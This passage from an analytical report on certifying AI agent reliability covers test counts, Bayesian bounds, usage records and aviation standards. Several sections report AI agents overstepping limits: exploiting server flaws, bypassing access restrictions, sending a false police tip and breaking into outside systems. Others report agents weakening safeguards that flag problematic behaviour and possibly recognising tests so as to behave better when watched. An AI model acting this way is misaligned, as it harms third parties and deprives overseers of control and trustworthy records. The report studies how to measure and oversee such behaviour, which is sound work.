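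A new model release poses a larger problem, because it replaces nearly everything the company has tested. If agents gain about one nine of reliability a year, as Ord's model implies at METR's latest doubling time, switching to next year's model would improve reliability about as much as 36,000 hours of testing and repair, which is how long it takes to go from 99% to 99.9% under the Musa–Okumoto model with $\theta = 1$. But the new model will have different weaknesses, and the old record is poor evidence of what they are. The company could keep the old agent to preserve its record, but it would give up the improvement.

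A changing mix of tasks can also look like reliability growth. Zhao reports in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 91% on one reading test and 55% on another. A tester who moved from the harder questions to the easier ones would see fewer failures even if nothing had been fixed. A company might do this unintentionally by rehearsing its difficult migrations first.

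### A growth formula derived from agent runs

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) connects the Goel–Okumoto formula to the steps within an agent's run. The method sorts steps into states, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, and estimates how often an agent moves from each state to every other state or directly to final success or failure. This gives a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next move depends only on the current state. A tester can use the chain to calculate the chance that the agent will succeed within a given number of steps, and can reject it if statistical checks show that it doesn't match the recorded runs.

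To derive the growth formula, the paper reduces the chain to one working state. At each step the agent succeeds with probability $\mu$, fails with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise continues. If both are small and failure is much rarer than success, the chance that it has succeeded by step $d$ is approximately

$$1-e^{-\mu d}$$

This is the Goel–Okumoto formula with $a = 1$ and $b = \mu$. For example, if each step has a 1% chance of success and a 0.01% chance of failure, about 63% of runs succeed within 100 steps.

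Goel and Okumoto's formula gives the number of failures that testers find while they repair a program over many runs, whereas in the Markov chain the same formula gives the chance that one run, without any repairs, has already succeeded. Many processes with a constant rate produce this curve, so the derivation gives no reason to expect a repaired agent's failures to follow the Goel–Okumoto model.

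The paper's own examples are also far from meeting the condition that failures be rare. Markov chains for seven agent frameworks, built from public summaries of their behaviour, gave calculated success rates of 6% to 45%. When failures are common, the paper recommends the exact formula for the chain instead of the Goel–Okumoto limit.

The paper tested the full method on artificial runs. For each of seven frameworks, it generated 400 runs from a known Markov chain, fitted the method to half of them and predicted the other half. The predicted and observed success curves differed by at most about 5 percentage points. This shows the method can recover a Markov chain when one exists, but not that real agents behave like one. The paper leaves tests on real runs from software and customer-service benchmarks for later work.

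Nobody appears to have published a growth model fitted to the failures of a real language-model agent under test and repair. The closest cases involve self-driving cars and an image classifier. According to Pan and colleagues, Faddi and colleagues (2025) attacked the classifier with altered images, retrained it, and fitted growth models to its mistakes. For agents, Pan and colleagues say the statistical tools are ready but the records are missing, because public collections of incidents leave out successful work.

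A company could build such a record from its own rehearsals. It would have to note the length of each task, the exact version of the agent, every failure and every later change. Before each run, it could also record what several growth models predict, then check the predictions as the Waymo team did. But Zhao and colleagues had 528 failures, while an agent in the calculations above with 20 faults or a decay parameter of 0.1 would fail only 20 to 24 times in its first 4,000 hours. That is enough to expose a badly biased forecast, but probably not to choose between models that predict very different amounts of further testing to reach the next nine of reliability.

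## Failure-free tests and the reliability they can certify

A growth model forecasts how an agent will perform while engineers are still repairing it. A company that doesn't trust the forecast can instead freeze the agent's model, prompts and tools and count how many runs it completes without a failure. A long enough failure-free record puts an upper limit on the true failure rate, regardless of earlier repairs.

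### How many runs it takes

If the agent's true reliability on billing migrations is $R$ and its runs are independent, it completes $n$ of them in a row with probability $R^n$. To certify with 95% confidence that reliability is above $R$, the overseer has to keep this probability to at most $\alpha = 5\%$. She needs $R^n \le \alpha$, or

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln R}$$

At 95% confidence, the required number of failure-free runs, $n$, is 299 for 99% reliability, 2,995 for 99.9% and 29,956 for 99.99%. As a rule of thumb, $n$ is three divided by the failure rate, so each additional nine takes ten times as many runs. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the count much less, from 2,995 to 4,603 for 99.9% reliability.

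If the agent fails once or twice, the overseer can still certify it, but with more runs. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, use the standard exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, to certify agents whose inner workings the tester can't see. With $k$ failures in $N$ runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur with probability $\alpha$:

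$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{N}{j}p^j(1-p)^{N-j}=\alpha$$

Solving for $N$ at 95% confidence gives these counts:

| Reliability to certify | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

The overseer has to choose a column before she starts. Suppose she plans 299 runs, sees one failure and extends the test to 473 runs. An agent with exactly 99% reliability can then pass with no failures in 299 runs or one failure in 473, so its chance of passing is 7.6% instead of 5%.

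A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. To have a 90% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure, an agent needs a true reliability of about 99.9965%, which means failing 28 times less often than the threshold allows. If the overseer instead plans 6,294 runs and allows up to two failures, a reliability of about 99.98% gives the same chance of passing.

Certifying 99.9% reliability on 40-hour migrations takes 2,995 failure-free runs, equivalent to 119,800 hours of human work, or about 60 person-years. Certifying 99% takes about six person-years, and 99.99% about 600. The agent's running costs may be modest by comparison. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts the cost of a complex run with a leading model at $5 to $15, or about $15,000 to $45,000 for 2,995 runs, though a 40-hour migration probably costs more than that. The harder part is finding thousands of billing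 systems that differ in the ways real ones do, and checking the results. At an hour of review per migration, the checking alone would take one person a year and a half.

### What a clean record implies about the next task

A certificate puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but the overseer may want to know how likely the next migration is to succeed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses Bayesian inference to estimate this probability. The method starts with a prior, meaning how plausible each possible failure rate is before testing, and updates it with the test results.

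Suppose the overseer knows nothing about the hazard rate $\lambda$ and treats all values as equally plausible. After $T$ hours without a failure, each value keeps a weight of $e^{-\lambda T}$, the probability of such a clean record at that hazard rate. The chance of surviving another $t$ hours, averaged over these weights, is

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda T}e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda}=\frac{T}{T+t}$$

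When $t$ equals $T$, this probability is one half, so an agent that has worked for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of working the next 1,000 without one.

The Musa–Okumoto model with a decay parameter of 1 led to the same formula, so the overseer again needs 999 migrations for a 99.9% chance that the next one succeeds, but here all 999 must succeed. That is about a third of the 2,995 that a certificate requires. The chance of success is an average over possible failure rates, so it can be high even if she still gives some weight to bad ones, whereas a certificate requires a record that would be very unlikely at those rates.

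Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing can't support reliability claims far beyond the length of the test unless the tester already has strong beliefs about the system's reliability. Someone who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only 1,000 hours, must practically believe the claim before testing begins.

### Life-critical failure rates

Some systems need reliability far beyond these figures. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a typical requirement for aircraft control, a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a 10-hour mission. Such a system would fail about once in 10 billion hours. The first failure would take 1.1 million years on average to appear when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

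Repairing the software during testing doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli took failure data from six experimental programs and extended each program's improvement trend until it would meet the requirement. The first program would need 23 repairs, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last fault would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend holds at failure rates no one has observed. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times.

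Most work that people delegate to agents needs far less reliability than this. A reliability of 99.9% on a 40-hour migration means a hazard rate of about 1 in 40,000 per hour, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate. Testing at that level is expensive but possible. They also found that even the one-in-a-billion requirement is testable for a system that receives inputs rarely and processes them quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time drops to 16 days. Migrations are also rare, but each test takes an agent hours, and someone then has to check the result.

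An overseer could try to reach high reliability more easily by giving the same migration to three agents and accepting a result on which two agree, but the benefit depends on whether the agents fail independently. Butler and Finelli examined this approach with three separately written programs, each of which fails on one input in a million. If the programs fail independently, two fail on the same input about three times in a trillion. At one input per second, the chance of a system failure within an hour is about one in 100 million. If they don't fail independently, that chance could be as high as one in 100.

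Experiments contradict the assumption that versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independent versions would. Testers also cannot establish independence for highly reliable programs. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as if they were independent. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure.

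Littlewood and Strigini explain why even teams that never communicate produce programs that fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the input is probably hard and another program is more likely to fail too. Suppose two agents each fail on half of the hardest 2% of migrations and on no others. Each is 99% reliable, but both fail on one migration in 200, rather than the one in 10,000 expected if their failures were independent. The failures of three copies of the same language model probably overlap even more, since repeated runs in METR's data tended to succeed or fail on the same tasks.

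### Starting from partial knowledge

The even odds for the next 1,000 hours apply to an overseer who knows nothing beforehand. Usually she knows something, but to use that knowledge in standard Bayesian inference she would have to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify those probabilities. When the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on them.

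Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor state only the part of her prior belief that she can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the agent fails in fewer than one in 10,000 migrations". Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion after the tests.

Zhao and colleagues, whose work on Waymo's disengagements also covered this method, proved that the worst prior puts all its weight on just two failure rates. Let $\varepsilon$ be the low failure rate that the overseer believes the agent has achieved, $\theta$ her confidence in this before testing, and $p$ the failure rate she wants to rule out. After a clean record, the worst case has weight $\theta$ on $\varepsilon$ itself and the rest just above $p$. Her confidence that the true failure rate is at most $p$ is then at least

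$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the claim that self-driving cars cause no more fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. The ordinary calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality for 95% confidence. A company that is already 90% sure its cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million. If it is 10% sure, it needs 476 million.

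For the migrations, suppose the overseer wants to certify 99.9% reliability and thinks the agent may already reach 99.99%, which is a tenth of the allowed failure rate. If she is 90% sure of this before testing, she needs 830 clean runs instead of the 2,995 in the ordinary calculation. If she is 50% sure, she needs 3,270, and if she is 10% sure, she needs 5,710. The method saves runs only if she starts out more than about 56% sure. The comparison is loose, because 95% is a degree of belief in this method, while in the ordinary calculation it describes how rarely a bad agent passes the test.

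The overseer needs grounds for the prior belief. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety system that can stop the vehicle and that engineers can verify by conventional means. A comparable safeguard for the migration would be a small program that makes the original database read-only. Checking that program thoroughly would justify a strong belief that the agent won't destroy the original data, but not that it will convert the data correctly. This method also can't support a claim stronger than the prior belief. If the overseer has grounds to believe only in 99.99% reliability, no number of clean runs will certify 99.999%.

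Another kind of prior knowledge, the probability that a system has no relevant faults at all, helps with predictions over a long period (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013, *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*). If that probability is 50%, a clean record implies at least an 80% chance of an equally long clean period to come, compared with an even chance without this knowledge. If it is 90%, the chance is above 95%. Nobody could credibly claim such probabilities for a language model's work as a whole, but one might for the read-only safeguard.

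Passing the tests supports the least confidence in an agent when the overseer's prior is that a faulty agent would fail at a moderate rate, low enough to survive the tests but high enough to matter afterwards. If the overseer instead assumed that any faulty agent would fail every time, a single success would prove the agent faultless. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to more detailed prior beliefs and to records that contain failures. They warn that a prior which is conservative for one claim may not be for another, so the overseer has to redo the calculation for each claim.

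### When an agent can keep its progress

An overseer may also want to certify that an agent can't do something. Developers test whether a model could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources and setting up its own infrastructure. Complete successes are rare, so testers divide the task into milestones, place the agent at the start of each one, and let it try several times. A clean record here means that the agent never passed a milestone.

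*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses results from 2024 in which two early Gemini models failed all ten tries at each of four milestones. It calculates how many real attempts an agent with this record could make, with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. An attempt is one try at one milestone. The limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed.

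The difference comes from the number of ways to succeed. Forty failures in a row are compatible, at this confidence level, with a success rate of up to 8.8% at each milestone. An agent that loses its progress after a failure has to pass all four milestones in a row, with probability $0.088^4$, or about 6 in 100,000. Such a streak could begin at 166 points in 169 attempts, so the overall chance of success stays just under 1%. An agent that keeps its progress needs four successes anywhere among its attempts. Ten attempts contain 210 different sets of four, which raises the overall chance to 0.8%, and an eleventh attempt brings it above 1%.

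To certify a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 failure-free tests if failures erase all progress, and about 16 million if they erase none. This gap widens as the number of attempts grows.

An overseer can influence which case applies. If the environment persists from one run to the next, a password the agent finds on Monday is still there on Tuesday. Wiping the environment, including the agent's notes, after each run brings her closer to the first case.

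The calculation has assumptions that the tests can't check. There must be no route to the goal that avoids the milestones, and the agent must not do better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points. A shared cause of success would also invalidate the result. Suppose that in one run out of ten, the agent finds a method that works at all four milestones, and in the other runs it fails at every one. Separate tests would show a 10% success rate at each milestone. Multiplying those rates would give a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing all four in a row, when the true chance is 1 in 10.

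### What voids a certificate

Shared causes of failure weaken ordinary certificates too, because the formula $R^n$ assumes that runs are independent. If 300 migrations use only 30 different databases, they may give as few as 30 independent results, which is enough to certify 90% reliability but not 99%.

Runs can also affect one another through what the agent remembers. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of benchmark questions without clearing the conversation between questions. For Claude's reasoning questions and GPT-5.2's coding questions, a statistical model in which performance drifts between better and worse states predicted later results more accurately than one that assumed independence. The sessions were artificial, but the finding suggests that a certificate based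 on such sessions would overstate the agent's reliability.

The simplest remedy is to start every test in a fresh session, as GS and colleagues do by resetting the simulator before each run. But the certificate then covers only work that also starts fresh. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* excludes agents that carry memory from task to task for this reason. If dependence is unavoidable, the overseer can include her doubts about independence in the calculation. Salako and Zhao (2022) do this in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* to derive conservative limits on the failure rate from failure-free records. Including these doubts may weaken the guarantee, since Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change the result significantly.

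A certificate also fails when the tests are unlike real use. If 1% of the company's migrations involve an old invoice format that never appears in the tests, and the agent always gets it wrong, 2,995 test runs without a failure will certify 99.9% reliability for an agent that is at most 99% reliable in use. Even small differences can matter: Xingyu Zhao cites an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, in which changing only the format of the prompt shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. He recommends sampling the ways users phrase a request as well as the requests themselves. Testers can also run rare, difficult cases more often than they occur in real use, then reduce their weight in the estimate, which gives more information about them without distorting the result.

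Errors in grading set a limit that more testing can't overcome. If reviewers miss half of all failures, 2,995 apparently clean runs certify only 99.8% reliability. If they miss nine out of ten, the runs certify 99%. In a study that Xingyu Zhao describes, people overlooked some of language models' wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, shows that when another language model does the grading, grading more samples doesn't reduce its systematic errors. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that as computers made it practical to run large numbers of tests, doubts about the test equipment and the grading became the main limit on what testers could claim.

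Mouzouni proposes asking the system each question several times, taking its most frequent answer, and having a person check a sample of 50 to 100 of these answers. That is too small a sample to guarantee high reliability. The guaranteed rate is the number of correct answers divided by one more than the number checked, so a perfect score on 100 checks gives 99.0%, and 99.9% would take at least 999 checks. Mouzouni tested the method on single questions, not long tasks. For migrations, the overseer could plant known errors in finished work and count how many the reviewers find. Comparing reviewers with one another isn't enough because, as Xingyu Zhao points out, they may all miss the same errors.

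After a model update, the overseer's certificate applies to an agent she no longer uses. Xingyu Zhao cites a comparison in which versions of ChatGPT only months apart behaved substantially differently. A good history of updates provides limited reassurance. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for successive products of one development method. If a developer's last ten releases all met the threshold and the overseer starts with no other knowledge, the formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next release will meet it too.

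Even if she is certain that the new agent is better, she can't reuse her beliefs about the old one. Suppose she thought the old agent was equally likely to never fail or to fail one run in ten. After 100 clean runs, she could be practically certain that the next 100 would succeed, because an agent that fails one run in ten would almost certainly have failed by then. Now suppose she thinks the new agent is equally likely to never fail or to fail one run in 200. It is at least as good as the old agent in both cases, but after 100 clean runs the chance that the next 100 succeed is only 85%, because an agent that fails one run in 200 could easily have passed the first 100.

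The overseer can, however, check with far fewer runs whether an update has made the agent much worse. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario. A sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, cut the number of runs by 78%. Bhardwaj also found that comparing the agent's sequences of actions before and after an update detected changes 86% of the time in a setting where pass-or-fail results detected none. These methods can give early warning but can't replace the certificate. Any rule that accepts an agent after $n$ clean runs will also accept a bad one with probability at least $R^n$, so certifying 99.9% reliability takes 2,995 clean runs even if the overseer checks the results after each one.

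A language model might recognise a test, for example by noticing that a customer database contains invented names. The flight software that Butler and Finelli had in mind couldn't do this. If the model then works more carefully, or refrains from something it would otherwise do, its clean record doesn't show how it will behave in real work. Suppose an agent recognises 99% of tests and never fails those. Of 2,995 clean runs, only about 30 show how it behaves when it believes the work is real, and 30 clean runs certify only 90% reliability. Xingyu Zhao's list of ten matters to settle before making a reliability claim about a language model doesn't include test recognition. The closest evidence so far in the agent studies is that some agents took advantage of something only a test offers, by finding GAIA's answers in online copies of the benchmark.

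More runs of the same kind don't help if the agent recognises nearly all of them as tests. The overseer has to make the tests harder to recognise, for example by using copies of recent customer jobs with the original instructions, and by mixing them with live work so that the agent can't identify them by their timing or tools. She can also have reviewers grade a random sample of live jobs by the same standard. If the agent fails more often on those than in the tests, she should stop relying on the certificate, whether the cause is recognition or some other difference between the tests and live work.

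## Records of agents and automated vehicles in use

Once an agent does real jobs, its record grows without anyone building tests, and the jobs come from the mix of work that matters. Anthropic, for example, analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. If the sessions were independent and all had been confirmed free of failures, we could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 1 in 130,000. But nobody can check that many sessions by hand, and users had chosen which tasks to give the agent.

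### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without human help. The table gives figures from its November 2026 report, as summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

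OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes how the company made such estimates. An AI classifier looked for evidence of how each task had turned out. OpenAI sorted the tasks by the time a human would probably need and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. The company updated its method for the November comparison, so some details may have changed.

Leaving out uncertain cases can distort the reported success rate considerably. If a classifier judges 80 out of 100 tasks and finds 40 successes, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on the other 20. The task lengths are uncertain too. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had language models estimate how long changes to OpenAI's public Codex code would take an engineer, and it warns that such estimates are imperfect.

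Completing a task without help is a stricter standard than completing it. In the September report, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was still true in October, the 35% unaided rate would mean that more than 70% of tasks succeeded, with or without help.

An intervention doesn't show that the agent would have failed. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code. Only 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough to carry on alone. Records also omit some of the help that agents get. A researcher may spend an hour dividing a project into manageable pieces before the session starts, or repair the result afterwards.

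A log-logistic curve through the two October figures, placed at task lengths of three and six hours, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, far below METR's 27 hours. The interventions and messier tasks probably explain some of the difference. How well the human used for comparison knows the code may explain more. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who know the code, a little over two hours for them could be 12 to 42 hours for the newcomers METR has in mind.

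The two sources' estimates are closer for the pace of progress. If the log-logistic slope is 1, OpenAI's figures imply that the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.9 to 3.6 between March and October. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months implies a factor of 3.9 over the same seven months.

However, OpenAI cautions that some of its improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models for users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, raising the share of monitoring from 20% to 40% would lift the overall success rate from 36% to 47%, even if the agents stayed the same.

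The bias can also go the other way. OpenAI's September report says that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this effect, but the three-hour tasks they delegate can also get harder over time. The 46% success rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. The rate for three-hour tasks in general is probably lower, because people tend to keep the ones they expect an agent to get wrong.

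### How long agents run unattended

Anthropic's study of autonomy, published in February 2026, measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted more than about 45 minutes in early January, up from 25 minutes three months before. These figures measure how long the agent ran, not how long a person would take to do the same work.

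Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than users gave them, because the longest stretches of autonomous work had lengthened without jumps when new models came out, and because METR had put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. But that model's 80% horizon was less than half an hour, and users who needed 99% reliability would have been limited to much shorter tasks still. Short runs may therefore have been a sensible response to the agent's failure rate, at least where mistakes had serious consequences.

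New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in, though it acknowledges another possible explanation, that they attempted harder tasks.

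Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These stops help an overseer only if they come at the right moments, which the study didn't measure.

The same study examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. About 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions during a migration would take about four irreversible ones.

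People have since begun to delegate longer work. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 70.2% of sampled individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had given it at least one job that would probably have taken a person over an hour. The figure doesn't measure how many of those jobs succeeded.

OpenAI's own researchers have gone much further. In October their agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). More than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents working at once at their daily peak. Nobody can follow about 46 hours of agent work in a day, so most of it runs unwatched, whatever the formal rules on supervision. The recorded failures are then mainly those that an automatic check catches or that someone runs into later.

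### Failures that a completion rate leaves out

A completion rate can even count a failure as a success. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of conduct that the company had not intended:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
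- It worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

An agent that fetched a forbidden page through a shortened link might well go on to finish its task. If unauthorised actions count as failures, the run failed, but a program that scores only the result would pass it. The same could happen in the billing migration if the agent found an administrator's password and used it to get past a locked table.

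Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, though some involved websites of US government agencies. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. We can't calculate a failure rate from these cases because the report describes examples, not a sample of all runs.

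Detection can be slow. In one of the cases, from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October 2026 that the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident.

A more serious incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the written records of runs. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth case, from January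 2026, only in August, when staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

This is good evidence that such incidents were rare, but weaker than the number of transcripts suggests. The search found all four known cases, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a search that catches only 47% of such incidents. The known cases may also be easier to find than unknown ones. A search for signs of internet access wouldn't find a wrong currency conversion inside a company's own database.

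The number of transcripts is also a poor denominator for a failure rate. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million, while three in the first 141,000 is 1 in 47,000. Claude probably had no opportunity to break into a real system in most of the larger set. The relevant rate for an agent about to get such an opportunity is the rate among only those runs that included one.

Some failures can make the record less accurate. EconoTimes mentions an OpenAI incident report from October in which two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. If an agent switches off a check during a migration, later failures may not be logged, and the record will seem to improve.

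### What it takes to measure rare failures on the road

Records of automated cars are better than records of agents for measuring rare failures. Operators know how many miles the cars have driven, and a serious crash is hard to miss. A crash also doesn't depend on a safety driver's decision to take over, unlike the disengagements to which researchers fitted growth models.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

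Measuring the death rate, rather than showing that it is below a limit, takes much longer. With $d$ deaths in the record, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96/\sqrt{d}$ of the estimate. A margin of 20% therefore requires

$$d \approx \left(\frac{1.96}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 96$$

At the death rate for human drivers, 96 deaths would occur over about 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive. To measure a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 migrations this precisely, an overseer would need about 96,000 migrations, compared with 2,995 migrations without a failure to certify that the rate is no higher.

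Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Over that distance, human drivers would be expected to cause 1.4 deaths and would have about a one-in-four chance of causing none. Even a record without deaths would therefore have been weak evidence that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The total has grown since, but it is still far below 8.8 billion miles.

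Injuries are common enough to allow an earlier comparison. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because the cars had been in only a handful of such crashes. The evidence for a reduction was strong, but its size was uncertain.

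Waymo's own staff did this work, which is a reason for outsiders to check it. US rules require companies to report crashes of automated cars, so outsiders can at least examine the crash counts. The crash rate of human drivers is harder to establish because people often don't report minor crashes to the police. Researchers have to estimate how many are missing, and a high estimate makes the automated cars look better. Underreporting matters less for serious injuries, which seldom go unreported.

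Waymo also chooses where and when its cars drive. The study compared them with people on similar roads in the same areas, but its results don't apply to snow or to cities where the company doesn't operate. The average human driver is also a debatable standard, since the average includes drunk and exhausted people and old cars with few safety features. A self-driving car could be safer than that average and still be less safe than an alert person driving a new car.

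Waymo's remote staff sometimes answer a car's questions in confusing situations, so the record describes the cars and the staff together. If Waymo halved that staff, the old record might no longer apply. Likewise, a company whose engineers watch every migration has measured the agent's reliability under supervision.

### Making a record of use more informative

The overseer can correct some of these biases in her own records. Staff choose which tasks to delegate, for example, and she could offset this by occasionally picking tasks for the agent at random. Suppose staff delegate 80% of their tasks, on which the agent succeeds 97% of the time, and keep the other 20%, on which it would succeed 70% of the time. The recorded success rate would be 97%, but the rate across all tasks would be 91.6%. If the agent also tried 50 randomly chosen tasks that staff had kept, working on copies, it would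 fail about 15, enough to show that staff were right to keep them.

Copies of the agent can also be used to test whether help was necessary. When an engineer steps in, the company could save the state of the work and let a second copy continue alone from there. If the copy usually recovers, the unaided completion rate understates how often the agent would finish alone, but if it usually fails, each intervention should count as a failure that a person prevented.

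When failures can surface late, the overseer should compare jobs at the same age. If an agent always fails 2% of its jobs, with half of the failures discovered within a month and the rest after six months, its jobs from last month will show a failure rate of at most 1%, and those from last year 2%. A manager comparing the two figures will think the agent has become twice as reliable. Counting only the failures discovered within a month of each job's completion removes this false trend, but it misses the half discovered later.

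Frequent updates leave only a short record for each version of an agent. If a company delegates 3,000 migrations in a year and changes the agent every month, each version handles only about 250. If none of those 250 fails, the record bounds that version's failure rate at about 1.2%, while 3,000 clean runs of one version would bound it at 0.1%. The company can pool the versions to get the lower figure only if it assumes that no update made the agent worse.

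## Reliability levels that safety standards and regulators demand

An overseer who has measured an agent's failure rate still has to decide whether that rate is low enough. Engineers in aviation, industrial safety and nuclear power make the same decision using numerical limits for systems whose failure can kill people.

### One catastrophe in a billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bases its limits on how bad a failure would be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of large aircraft, gives these limits on the average probability of a failure:

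| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

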